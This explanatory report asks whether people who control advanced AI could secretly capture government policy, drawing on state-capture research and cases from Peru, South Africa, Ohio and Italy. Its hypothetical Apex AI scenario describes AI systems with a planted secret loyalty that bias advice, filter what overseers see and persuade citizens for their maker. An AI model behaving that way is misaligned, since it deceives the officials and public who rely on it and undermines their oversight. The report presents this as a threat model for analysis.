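# Could a small group controlling advanced AI secretly steer government policy for its own benefit?

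## What exactly is the claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft documents, analyse data and give advice, and governments are among their customers. A few companies build the strongest of these systems, and within each company a few people decide how to train them and who may use them. The claim of hidden capture is that such people could secretly gain control over a government's decisions and obtain laws that benefit themselves and a narrow circle of insiders at the public's expense. They would do this without a coup, leaving elections, parliament and courts in place. Citizens would still choose representatives, but their votes would no longer affect the decisions that the insiders care about.

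The claim combines research on state capture, which grew out of the collapse of communism, with recent writing on AI and political power. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) described firms in the former Soviet bloc that had shaped laws and regulations to their own advantage, at considerable cost to everyone else. The recent writing includes *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile that Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought wrote for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Hadshar's concern extends beyond the capture of one government. She fears that a handful of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future. Secretly capturing a government is one way this could happen, but it would do harm even if it affected only one country's tax code.

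### Who controls the strongest AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes so much computing power and money that few organisations try. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (which belongs to Alphabet), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. At most of them the founders can outvote everyone else. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, traces the pattern to Alphabet and Meta, whose founders own a minority of the shares but hold stock with extra votes. According to SpaceX's filings, Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, which gives Musk a clear majority. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according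 to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that a separate trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders in effect choose the other three. The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake can appoint and remove the directors of the business, although Whitehead notes that many of the same people sit on both boards.

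The term "AI elite" means the few company leaders, owners and senior officials who decide how to train and use the strongest AI systems. It includes a chief executive who can order a change in a model's training and a defence official who decides which models the military will run. The term does not imply that these people cooperate. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

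Whoever controls a model can also decide who may use it. Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The public can use a related model, Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict some high-risk capabilities. Exclusive access means being able to use AI much stronger than anything available to rivals, officials and the public. Anthropic limits Mythos for safety and shares it with outside partners, but the arrangement shows that a company can hold back its strongest system while selling a more restricted one.

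### Two scenarios

Hadshar illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems improve very fast. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Fearing that China will overtake the United States, the US government merges all American AI development into one project under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and also supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

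By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the president wants to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI. The combined firm would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models generated for the council predict collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The council's systems all run on Apex technology and favour Apex in ways too subtle for weaker models to detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments in its favour, since most of those advisers are lesser versions of Apex or Paradox models. Three years later the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see, so the executives have no need to seize the council outright, though they could.

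In this scenario, Apex prevails over the president by keeping a measure from taking effect. It does so without bribing anyone or needing Congress to pass a bill, and it leaves no new statute for critics to read. But the scenario depends on a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition that someone has deliberately put into a model to advance a particular actor's interests.

Hadshar gave a looser picture in an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 18 December 2025. The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, could not see why citizens of a country like the United States would let anyone take back political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar did not expect Americans to lose the vote either. She imagined small groups inside the parties choosing the candidates, with growing help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so that the candidates on offer approve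 of those companies. In her scenario, almost nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

In the first story, Apex skews the advice that reaches people already in office, whereas in the second, the oligarchs influence who gets into office. The second story also needs less deception, because contented voters may know roughly who runs the country and not mind. That would be closer to open rule by the rich than to hidden capture.

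Neither story is a forecast. Hadshar calls the Apex scenario very stylised, and *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the post that introduced the profile, warns readers not to treat the profile as a consensus view. People who study the risk disagree about whether to fear a company's chief executive or a head of state. They also disagree about whether anyone has to seek power deliberately, since economic forces might concentrate it among a few people who never sought it. The hidden-capture claim is that insiders steer policy on purpose, so it assumes deliberate power-seeking.

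### Capture, corruption and lobbying

Joel Hellman and Daniel Kaufmann developed the idea of state capture while working at two development banks. *State Capture in Transition*, their statement to South Africa's commission of inquiry into the subject, distinguishes it from administrative corruption by what the payment buys, not by the size of the bribe or the rank of the official. In administrative corruption, someone pays an official to bend the application of an existing rule. A driver who slips a police officer a small sum to escape a fine does this, and so does a large firm that pays a politician for an exemption from a regulation. In state capture, the payment shapes the rule itself. For example, a mining company might pay legislators to write a licensing law that only it can satisfy.

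Hellman and Kaufmann built on an older and narrower idea, regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971. In regulatory capture, an industry turns only the rules that directly affect it to its own benefit. State capture can involve any law, including those on property, courts and elections.

Their original definition required illicit private gains for officials, so it would exclude Apex. Later work broadened it in two ways. Hellman and Kaufmann came to argue that capture can be legal, because an elite that shapes the law also shapes what the law forbids, for instance in campaign finance. R4D's *State Capture Matters* notes that many scholars now count state actors among the possible captors, whereas the first studies looked only at private ones. Under the broader definition, state capture means private or political insiders shaping laws and rules for their own gain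 at the public's expense. That includes Apex, and it would also include a minister who used a government's AI systems to write rules that benefit friends.

Kaufmann's companion essay for R4D uses a story to illustrate why capture can outlive any one government. When two journalists asked the chef at a presidential palace how he coped with the changing tastes of so many heads of state, he supposedly replied that "presidents come and go, but the list of dinner guests doesn't change."

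Ordinary lobbying is a different matter. AALEP's *The Issue of Definition* reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, defines lobbying as oral or written communication with a public official to influence legislation, policy or administrative decisions. The OECD's *Recommendation on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2010) treats lobbyists as people with valid interests who bring officials useful knowledge. Ordinary lobbying is lawful, rivals can contest it, and the public can see at least part of it. For example, an AI company is lobbying in this sense if it meets a committee's staff to oppose a draft safety bill, enters the meeting in a public register and faces a consumer group arguing the opposite, even if the company wins.

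Hidden capture is state capture in which the actor, the means or the beneficiary is concealed from those who could object. Suppose a company supplies a ministry with an AI drafting assistant that it has secretly trained to prefer wording that suits the company. The officials believe the help is neutral, so they have no reason to seek a second opinion. The company may do this without breaking any bribery law or asking anyone for anything.

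Hidden capture requires both concealment and a gain for insiders at the public's expense. Secrecy alone is not enough, because a trade association may keep quiet about a meeting and still want a law that serves the public well.

### Which part is secret

Parliaments normally publish the laws they pass, so anyone who suspects a statute can read it. A group that secretly steers policy through legislation therefore has to hide something other than the text, and there are three possibilities.

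The scheme can hide who acts, how they act, or who gains. To hide who acts, a company might fund an apparently independent institute whose experts then call for the company's preferred bill. The drafting assistant is an example of hiding the means, since people know which firm supplied the tool but not what the firm did to it. The usual way to hide who gains is a single-beneficiary provision, a clause written in general terms that in practice benefits one firm or a handful of people. For example, a tax relief might apply to every data centre above a certain size that began construction before a certain date. If only one data centre met both conditions, the relief would still read like industrial policy to anyone who didn't check which buildings qualified.

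The other council members know that Apex holds three seats, and any newspaper reader could work out who gains from the merger. Only the bias in the model's advice is secret, and the scheme depends on keeping it secret. Searching payments and share registers would not expose such a scheme, because those records would not show that the model is biased.

Published records are also incomplete. Governments classify some decisions, as in the Apex story, and if an adviser talks a minister out of a bill, it is never published.

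### Five premises

Set out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. Control of the strongest AI stays with a few people.
2. That control gives them an influence over lawmaking that others lack.
3. They want to use the influence for themselves, and they can act together.
4. Rivals, officials, courts, the press and voters fail to notice them or fail to stop them.
5. The resulting laws benefit the insiders, and the laws last.

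The voting arrangements at the leading companies give some support to the premise that a small group controls advanced AI. But five companies with a few powerful people in each are not one small group, and competition may keep the gap between their products narrow. Hadshar expects the gap to widen if AI systems start to improve AI systems, since a leader could then pull away from the others. She also says this might not happen, because the feedback could die out, companies that are behind could catch up, or cheaper methods could multiply the number of frontier developers.

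Qureshi objected that even the richest people alive cannot simply decide a major policy. Hadshar's answer was a prediction about more advanced AI than existed at the time. Turning money into human labour is slow, because people need training, refuse some tasks and are hard to organise in large numbers. With AI, an owner could turn money into millions of tireless workers almost at once, and could set them to lobbying each member of Congress individually. She conceded that if AI had stopped advancing in December 2025, she would have expected company influence to stay within the range already seen in history.

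The next premise concerns motive and coordination, and it is in tension with the premise about control. A company acting alone needs no agreement with rivals, but it must be far enough ahead that they cannot expose or match it. If several companies take part, none needs such a lead, but fierce competitors must trust one another with a dangerous secret. Qureshi observed that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. Hadshar replied that companies and governments are already racing for dominance in AI, even though a race may serve none of them.

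The premise about failed checks contains an "or", so the claim could still hold in part if a newspaper exposed the whole scheme but nobody had the power to undo it, though the capture would no longer be hidden. Hadshar says the checks might fail because events could move too fast for institutions to respond, or because people could lose the ability to understand what is happening. Qureshi doubted the second reason, because users already expect ChatGPT to be a poor judge of its own maker, OpenAI. Hadshar accepted that blatant bias would drive people away from such tools, but she worries about bias mild enough that people keep using them, especially journalists and courts, who may have no other way to keep up with the flow of information.

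The easiest premise to forget is that the group's influence would be permanent, and it needs defending because a new majority can repeal what an old one passed. When Qureshi asked why power concentrated through AI might not be reversible, Hadshar answered that a single dominant state would have no rivals left to conquer or outcompete it, and that AI systems might enforce deals between several powers in perpetuity. Hadshar's profile adds that people whose labour nobody needs could not usefully strike, and that AI could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Most of these reasons concern something far more extreme than a group capturing one country's laws. Her comparison of AI revenue to oil revenue applies more directly to a single government. Oil revenue can free a government from depending on its citizens' work and taxes. Norway has stayed democratic, but by her rough figures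 oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, against about 70% in the Gulf states. If AI companies came to supply nearly all of a state's income, its leaders would have little financial reason to oppose them. Hadshar acknowledges that Norway's record also allows a more hopeful reading, in which the strong democratic institutions it had before the oil money arrived helped keep it democratic.

The full claim fails if any one of its five premises fails, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it falls to about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises are true because the premises support one another. For example, a company with an overwhelming lead in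 AI would have more influence and would also be harder to catch. Multiplying estimates that ignore these links would make the claim look less likely than it is.

A weaker version of the claim can still be true if one premise is false. If the companies cannot act together, each might still win a few clauses for itself in the areas of law that concern it most, which would be partial capture. If the laws do not last, insiders might profit for one parliamentary term and lose everything at the next election, which would still be a serious abuse. If everyone notices the influence but nobody can stop it, it is not secret, and citizens at least know whom to blame.

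## Has a small group ever captured a government behind the scenes?

In the late 1990s Peru's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the name of its president, Alberto Fujimori, even though Peru had a constitution, regular elections, opposition parties, courts and a mostly private press. Montesinos paid politicians, judges and broadcasters to do as he wished, and he kept such thorough records that two economists could later work out what each part of the democratic system had cost him. Few cases of a small group controlling a government from behind the scenes have left so much evidence. Peru was not unique, though the evidence from other countries is patchier. Past captors usually needed more accomplices, and kept their secret less well, than the small group in the claim about AI.

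### Peru under Montesinos

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice without an established party, amid hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. He made Montesinos his adviser and the effective head of the national intelligence service. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed, and he won again in 1995. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) covers the last three years of the regime, 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was mainly trying to secure Fujimori a third term despite a constitutional limit. It draws on Montesinos's receipts and videotapes, and on legal, journalistic and academic sources in Peru.

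The money came largely from the state. Congress did not supervise the intelligence service's secret budget, and by 2000 Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of it each month without accounting for it. Other agencies, including the interior ministry and the armed forces, gave him about $750,000 a month more in unrecorded cash. He also skimmed money from state contracts and asked his partners in arms deals to contribute. His bookkeeper put the total at $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000.

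Montesinos had the people he bribed sign documents. A member of Congress who agreed to change sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a promise on congressional letterhead. In one promise, dated 22 April 2000, a congressman agreed to spend his whole five-year term taking instructions directly from whoever held the document. In November 1999, the television station Channel 2 signed a contract for $500,000 a month. In return, Montesinos could review every news programme before it aired, and the station needed his approval to broadcast anything about candidates or politics. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. The contract, which no court could have enforced, called him only "the Contractor", and he kept the single copy.

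He also filmed himself handing over the cash. Each tape proved that the other person had taken the money, so anyone who turned on Montesinos risked being exposed along with him. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss the man who held them.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Peru's Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. Most received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. For comparison, a member's official pay and expenses had come to about $9,000 a month in 1995. Securing the majority cost less than $300,000 a month in total.

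Bribing the judges cost roughly $250,000 a month, though this figure is partly a guess. McMillan and Zoido counted about $100,000 in monthly payments, then assumed typical bribes for 26 other judges whom a Peruvian account named as corrupt. Fujimori had already made the courts easier to control. After a 1995 reform, he could appoint "provisional" judges whom the government was free to dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary.

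Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, got $1.5 million of that, about five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians combined. He paid some tabloid newspapers by the item. One got $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article.

When a broadcaster refused to cooperate, Montesinos could have the station taken away. In 1997 Channel 2, then under its majority owner Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Peruvian law did not let foreigners own television stations, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said that he had turned down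 $19 million before losing his citizenship. But the takeover was public, and it drew opposition. People demonstrated in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned Peru, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing on the case, after which Fujimori withdrew the country from the court's jurisdiction.

Besides votes in Congress, the network secured a decision by judges on the National Elections Board to let Fujimori run for his third term. It benefited private interests with access to Montesinos as well as the rulers themselves. One tape shows an executive of a foreign mining company asking Montesinos to intervene with the Supreme Court in a dispute over a goldmine, and another shows Montesinos pressuring one of the judges. The court ruled for the company.

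One television station, Channel N, took no bribe. It was a cable news outlet with only tens of thousands of viewers, and it belonged to *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound family newspaper whose owners cared about its reputation. Montesinos thought the newspaper had too few readers to worry about. On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape at a press conference that showed Montesinos paying another congressman to change sides. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the station owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the bigger stations soon followed.

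The government collapsed within months of winning the election. Fujimori went to Japan and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their part in the network. Montesinos had kept the proof hidden, but many people had suspected for years that the government was corrupt, and a few independent newspapers had kept reporting on its abuses despite lawsuits and death threats.

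### What the price of a bribe reveals

McMillan and Zoido used the size of Montesinos's bribes to compare the strength of Peru's checks on power. They used revealed preference, a method economists use to infer how much people value something from what they will pay for it. If Montesinos wanted to escape every check, he should have paid the most to disable the one that threatened him most. He paid a typical television channel owner about a hundred times as much as a typical politician, so they concluded that television was the strongest check on his power.

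They gave two reasons for the difference, one of which was bargaining power. Montesinos needed about ten of the 69 opposition members, so if one asked for too much, he could try another. He bought a few more than he needed, so no single member could threaten to bring down his majority. But he had to control every widely watched television station, because any one of them could expose him to the whole country. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what complete control was worth to Montesinos.

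The other reason is that citizens need to coordinate to resist. A government can ignore one protester but not a million, and a sensible person protests only if others are likely to join in. When a scandal appears on national television, viewers learn about it and also learn that everyone else knows, which makes it much easier for them to act together.

McMillan and Zoido use a small model to argue that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos even without the judiciary, and that controlling both was worth more. Control of the judiciary, they argue, was worth nothing to him if television could still expose him.

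The bribes do not prove all of this, because a price depends on how many people can supply the same thing as well as on how badly the buyer needs it. Even if Congress could have stopped Fujimori altogether, its members would still have sold their votes cheaply, because there were 69 possible sellers for ten places. The low total for Congress is therefore weak evidence that Congress was a weak check. This bargaining argument explains most of the price gap without assuming that television had a special role, and we cannot tell from the prices alone which explanation is right.

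The cash figures also leave out other favors. Montesinos gave jobs to judges' relatives and helped television stations with lawsuits and debts, and the government became the country's biggest advertiser. Television owners were richer than judges and politicians, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them, although their debts may have made them easier to tempt. McMillan and Zoido say their finding applies only to Peru in the 1990s, but think it may extend to other new democracies, since cross-country studies link a free press with less corruption.

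Montesinos misjudged one of these prices. He valued news outlets by the size of their audience, so he thought Channel N was worth almost nothing. He overlooked that a small station could break a story that larger stations would feel unable to ignore. Anyone trying to capture a government today by controlling information would face the same difficulty, as long as some independent outlet could publish proof that others would repeat.

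### The capture economies after communism

In Peru, the bribes came from a man inside the state, while in the former Soviet bloc they often came from private firms. The original research on state capture used a 1999 survey to try to measure how common bribery by firms was. Its questions had to be worded so that business people might answer them honestly.

That summer, interviewers visited managers and owners in 22 countries, usually at 125 to 150 firms in each, but at 550 in Russia. To measure administrative corruption, they asked what share of annual revenue "firms like yours" typically paid to officials to get things done, such as obtaining a licence, settling taxes or clearing customs. Asking about "firms like yours" let managers describe these payments without admitting to making them.

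Hellman and colleagues then measured capture in two ways. For the first measure, managers said how much six practices had affected their own business:

- the sale of parliamentary votes on laws
- the sale of presidential decrees
- the sale of court decisions in criminal cases
- the sale of court decisions in commercial cases
- the central bank's mishandling of funds
- illicit private contributions to parties and election campaigns

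Each country's score was the average share of firms reporting a significant effect. For the second measure, managers reported whether their own firm had paid officials to influence the content of laws, decrees or regulations. The researchers called firms that had done so "captor firms" and put firms that shaped the rules without paying anyone in a separate category called "influence".

The scores divided the countries into two groups of eleven. In the high-capture group, which included Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Latvia, more than a quarter of firms said that capture had significantly affected them. The low-capture group included successful reformers such as Estonia and Slovenia, but also highly authoritarian Belarus and Uzbekistan. Hellman and colleagues explain that private firms in those two countries were too weak to capture anything. Their measure covers only capture by businesses,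 so it would have missed much of what Montesinos did.

Hellman and colleagues found that newer private companies turned to capture to compete with large industrial firms that had long-standing ties to the state. The older firms already had influence and rarely needed to buy it. The newcomers often turned to capture because the law gave them little protection. In effect, they bought for themselves the secure property rights that the state should have given everyone.

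In the high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, according to Hellman and Kaufmann, and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. This hurt other businesses. The business sector as a whole grew at less than half the rate of that in low-capture countries, and Hellman and colleagues put the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years. Captor firms did worse than their rivals where capture was rare, so paying for laws seems to have been profitable only where many officials were willing to sell them.

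In a companion study, *Intervention, corruption and capture*, Hellman and Schankerman (2000) argue that bribery distorts policy most when only a few firms can do it, since competing groups may partly cancel one another out. They measured the concentration of capture as one minus the ratio of captor firms to firms that the sale of laws had harmed or otherwise significantly affected. If 10 of 100 affected firms were captors, the score would be 0.9. They found that economic reforms improved the quality of government in countries with little capture but not in those with a lot, perhaps because the captors had shaped the reforms.

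The size of an AI elite would be a poor guide to how much of the government it controlled. Hellman and colleagues note that one powerful monopoly could capture a state more thoroughly than many weaker firms bidding against each other. A single company with a large lead in AI would be closer to that monopoly than five rivals of similar strength, unless the rivals wanted the same law.

The growth figures do not prove that capture caused the damage. Countries with weak courts may attract captors and also grow slowly for other reasons, and it is hard to separate these explanations with a single survey. Hellman and colleagues also admit that managers were partly speculating when they described what other firms had done. When the researchers studied growth, they relied on firms' reports of their own payments, but some captors will have denied paying.

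Still, in half of these countries, a large minority of managers believed that other people were buying laws and were willing to tell an interviewer so. The practice was an open secret among business people, though they may not have known who had paid for which clause.

### Measuring capture in 172 countries

The 1999 survey covered one region at an unusual time, when governments were rewriting property law and selling off whole industries. R4D published Kaufmann's later index of state capture, which covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. It combines 19 existing indicators in three groups. The first covers corruption in the legislature, top courts, executive and media, and the independence of the high court. The second covers political access, including vote buying, disclosure of campaign donations, and whether public money goes to favoured groups or to everyone. The third covers conditions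 that make capture easier, such as weak regulation and a large share of income and wealth going to the richest 1% and 0.1%. Kaufmann ranks countries from 0 to 100 on each group and averages the three ranks.

For 78 of the 172 countries, the ranks for capture and ordinary corruption are at least ten points apart. The United States and Chile have low to middling levels of conventional corruption but score much higher for capture. The American score has risen substantially since 1996. It increased sharply from 2017 and later began to fall. Armenia's score rose steeply and then dropped a long way, so a captured country does not necessarily stay captured.

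Kaufmann thinks the gap in rich countries comes partly from capture that is legal. Where police and courts work well, bribing an official is dangerous, so a company may find it safer to have the law changed, and conventional measures of corruption then detect little. An index cannot show how far lawful money and lobbying move policy in democracies.

Kaufmann acknowledges several of the index's limits. Nobody can observe capture directly, so he uses proxies. He advises readers to ignore differences smaller than about five to eight points. He also worries about stretching the concept to cover rulers as well as private firms, because a definition that excludes nothing could never be proved wrong.

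Another problem is that the index includes inequality, so a country can move up the ranking because its richest people have become richer, even if they have bought no laws. More importantly for hidden capture, none of the 19 indicators links a particular law to the person who wanted it. A scheme that fooled everyone might leave the ratings unchanged. The index can help identify countries where capture is more likely, but a high score is not evidence of a secret plot.

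### South Africa, Ohio and Italy

Investigators with legal powers can establish details that surveys cannot. Three official investigations did so, in quite different political systems.

In South Africa, the three Gupta brothers ran a group of businesses and were close to President Jacob Zuma. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo, which heard evidence from 2018, concluded in 2022 that the family had gained influence over appointments to the cabinet and to the boards of state-owned companies. Those companies then awarded contracts that benefited the Guptas and their associates. In the best-known deal, Transnet, the state rail and ports company, agreed to buy 1,064 locomotives for about 54 billion rand. International IDEA's *State capture* (2025) describes what the commission found as a conspiracy between people inside and outside the state to redirect public resources. Zuma and the Guptas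 have denied wrongdoing.

Information had been leaking for years before the commission sat. In 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him the job of finance minister. The country's public ombudsman published a report on the family's influence later that year, and journalists obtained a large cache of internal emails in 2017. Zuma resigned in February 2018. Appointments and contracts mattered more in this case than new laws, because whoever chooses a state company's board can often get a contract without changing the law.

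Ohio provides a much clearer example of a bought law. House Bill 6, which the state passed in July 2019, made electricity customers subsidise nuclear power plants. Ohio had only two, both owned by a bankrupt subsidiary of the utility company FirstEnergy, so this was close to a single-beneficiary provision. Opponents could see who would gain from the bill, but not that FirstEnergy and its affiliates had sent about $60 million to a nonprofit secretly controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. The nonprofit did not have to name its donors. Householder and his allies used the money to elect friendly legislators, make him speaker, pass the bill and then defeat a campaign to put it to a public vote.

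A consultant working on that campaign told the FBI that someone had offered him money for inside information, and he agreed to record conversations. Agents arrested Householder and four others in July 2020. FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid public officials in return for official action, and agreed to a $230 million penalty. A federal jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before customers had paid it, but left the law's subsidy for two old coal plants in place for several years after the scheme was exposed.

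Italy's case is the hardest to judge. Propaganda Due, or P2, was a Masonic lodge with a secret membership, led by the businessman Licio Gelli. In March 1981, police investigating the banker Michele Sindona searched Gelli's properties and found a list of 962 names. It included serving ministers, members of parliament, generals, the heads of the intelligence services, bankers and newspaper executives. The prime minister resigned soon after the government published the list, and parliament dissolved the lodge by law in 1982. A parliamentary commission under Tina Anselmi accepted the list as authentic and concluded that the lodge had tried to influence Italian politics in secret. Investigators also found a plan for gaining influence over parties, the press and broadcasting.

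P2 shows that a secret network could reach high into a democratic state, but its plan and membership list do not clearly show that it ran the state. No major statute can be traced to P2 as directly as House Bill 6 can to FirstEnergy. Some members may have joined to make contacts or advance their careers, and a Rome court acquitted leading members of political conspiracy in 1994.

| Case | Institutions involved | What the group obtained | People involved or aware | How long it lasted | How it came out |
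|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Congress, courts, television | A third presidential term and favourable court rulings | More than 1,400 faced charges | Best documented for 1998–2000 | A leaked videotape on a cable channel |
| South Africa | Presidency, cabinet, boards of state companies | Public contracts and appointments | Unknown, but included ministers, directors and middlemen | Much of Zuma's presidency, 2009–2018 | Officials who spoke out, an ombudsman's report, leaked emails |
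| Ohio | Speaker and majority in the state House | House Bill 6 | Five people arrested at first; some company executives also knew | About three years, 2017–2020 | An informant's recordings and an FBI investigation |
| Italy | Members in parliament, ministries, intelligence, banks and the press | Access and influence; no clearly attributable law | 962 names on the list, though not all need have known of a plan | Roughly the 1970s to 1981 | A police search in a different investigation |

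### What the cases share

Money left a trail in all four countries. Montesinos kept receipts, and investigators could follow payments through the companies around the Guptas and through the Ohio nonprofit. Italian police found the P2 list because they were investigating a banker. Large payments need a source and a recipient, and they usually pass through people who keep accounts.

The schemes also needed accomplices in positions of authority. Montesinos could not vote in Congress or present the evening news himself, so he had to pay people who could. Householder needed a majority of the Ohio House, although most of those who voted for the bill need not have known where the money came from. A group capturing a government may therefore need many people to cooperate but only a few to know the secret.

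In Peru and South Africa, the head of government was involved in the capture. According to Ismail's (2025) review of the research, scholars now generally understand state capture as close collusion between the state, usually the executive, and a narrow private elite. Peru fits this definition, except that Montesinos belonged to the executive himself rather than to a private elite. He boasted that Fujimori did nothing without his knowledge, and Fujimori was easier to manage because he had no established party. Ohio fits less well because the central figure was a legislator, though FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by a man about to become the state's chief utility regulator. He denied wrongdoing and died before trial. In Italy, the lodge had members in the executive, but that alone does not show that they acted on its orders.

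We know only about the schemes that somebody exposed. They shared traceable money, many accomplices and help from the top, but those features may be what got them caught. The known cases therefore don't show that hidden capture always involves these things, or that an AI company without them could not manage it.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose there are 200 schemes, half of which use traceable payments, and investigators uncover 80 of the schemes with payments but only 10 of those without. Almost nine in ten of the known cases (80 of 90) would then involve traceable payments, compared with half of all schemes. Someone who studied only the known cases would badly overestimate how much captors depend on bribes.

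The same problem affects estimates of how long such schemes last. The average time before exposure leaves out schemes that nobody has exposed, so it cannot show how long the most successful ones last. Leak rates calculated from known conspiracies have the same weakness.

None of this is evidence that undiscovered schemes are common. We would see the same four cases whether they were nearly the only ones or there were hundreds more. The 1999 survey reduces the problem a little, because managers described capture that no court or newspaper had exposed. But they could report only what they had noticed, so a manager who lost business because of a secretly bought law, but thought it was ordinary bad policy, would have told the interviewer that capture had not affected the firm.

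## How far do money and organised interests already steer policy?

Companies and wealthy people have long influenced governments, mostly by lawful means. To judge what control of advanced AI would add, we need to know how much influence money and organisation already bring. Most of the research concerns the United States, where lobbyists have to report their spending and pollsters have asked about policy for decades. Researchers disagree about how often rich people and organised interests get their way on issues that the public follows. There is stronger evidence that a company can do well on a small technical matter that few others are watching.

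### Why a few can beat the many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. Suppose an import rule raises prices, costing 100 million households 50 cents a year each, or $50 million in total. Five producers gain $8 million each, so the country as a whole loses $10 million. But a household that spent an afternoon fighting the rule would give up time worth far more than 50 cents, while each producer could spend millions defending it and still profit.

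Households also have a free-rider problem. Each would benefit from repeal whether or not it helped bring it about, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The five producers have the same incentive, but it matters less. If lobbying costs $2 million, any one of them could pay for all of it and still be $6 million better off.

Small groups don't always win. Two of them may want opposite things, and a politician can gain votes by telling households what the rule costs them. But Olson's argument suggests that insiders often don't need secrecy, because households could read the whole rule and still have no good reason to act.

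George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in his 1971 article on regulatory capture. He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them things they cannot get for themselves, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. People had usually assumed that governments imposed regulation on unwilling industries. One of his examples was American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and the limits tended to be stricter where the railways' typical journeys were short.

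### Whose wishes does policy follow?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure this influence across many issues. It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. Gilens had used the answers to estimate support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the wealthy. He and his assistants then checked whether the government had made each change within four years.

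They also recorded where powerful interest groups and big-spending industries stood on each proposal. Leaving aside the half weight they gave to groups with mild views, their score was:

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

Because the score uses logarithms, each extra group adds less than the one before. Five groups in favour and none against give a score of about 1.8, and ten give about 2.4, so doubling the number of groups raises the score by only a third.

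Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' views almost disappeared. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance rose from about 18% when one in five affluent people supported a proposal to about 45% when four in five did. The difference was similar for interest groups, with a 16% chance when five groups strongly opposed a proposal and a 47% chance when five strongly supported it.

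Gilens and Page estimated that business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as trade unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical issue. They found that individual groups of each kind were about equally influential.

Rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to say whose wishes the government is following, though many news reports concluded that the United States was an oligarchy. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich won 98 (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be chance.

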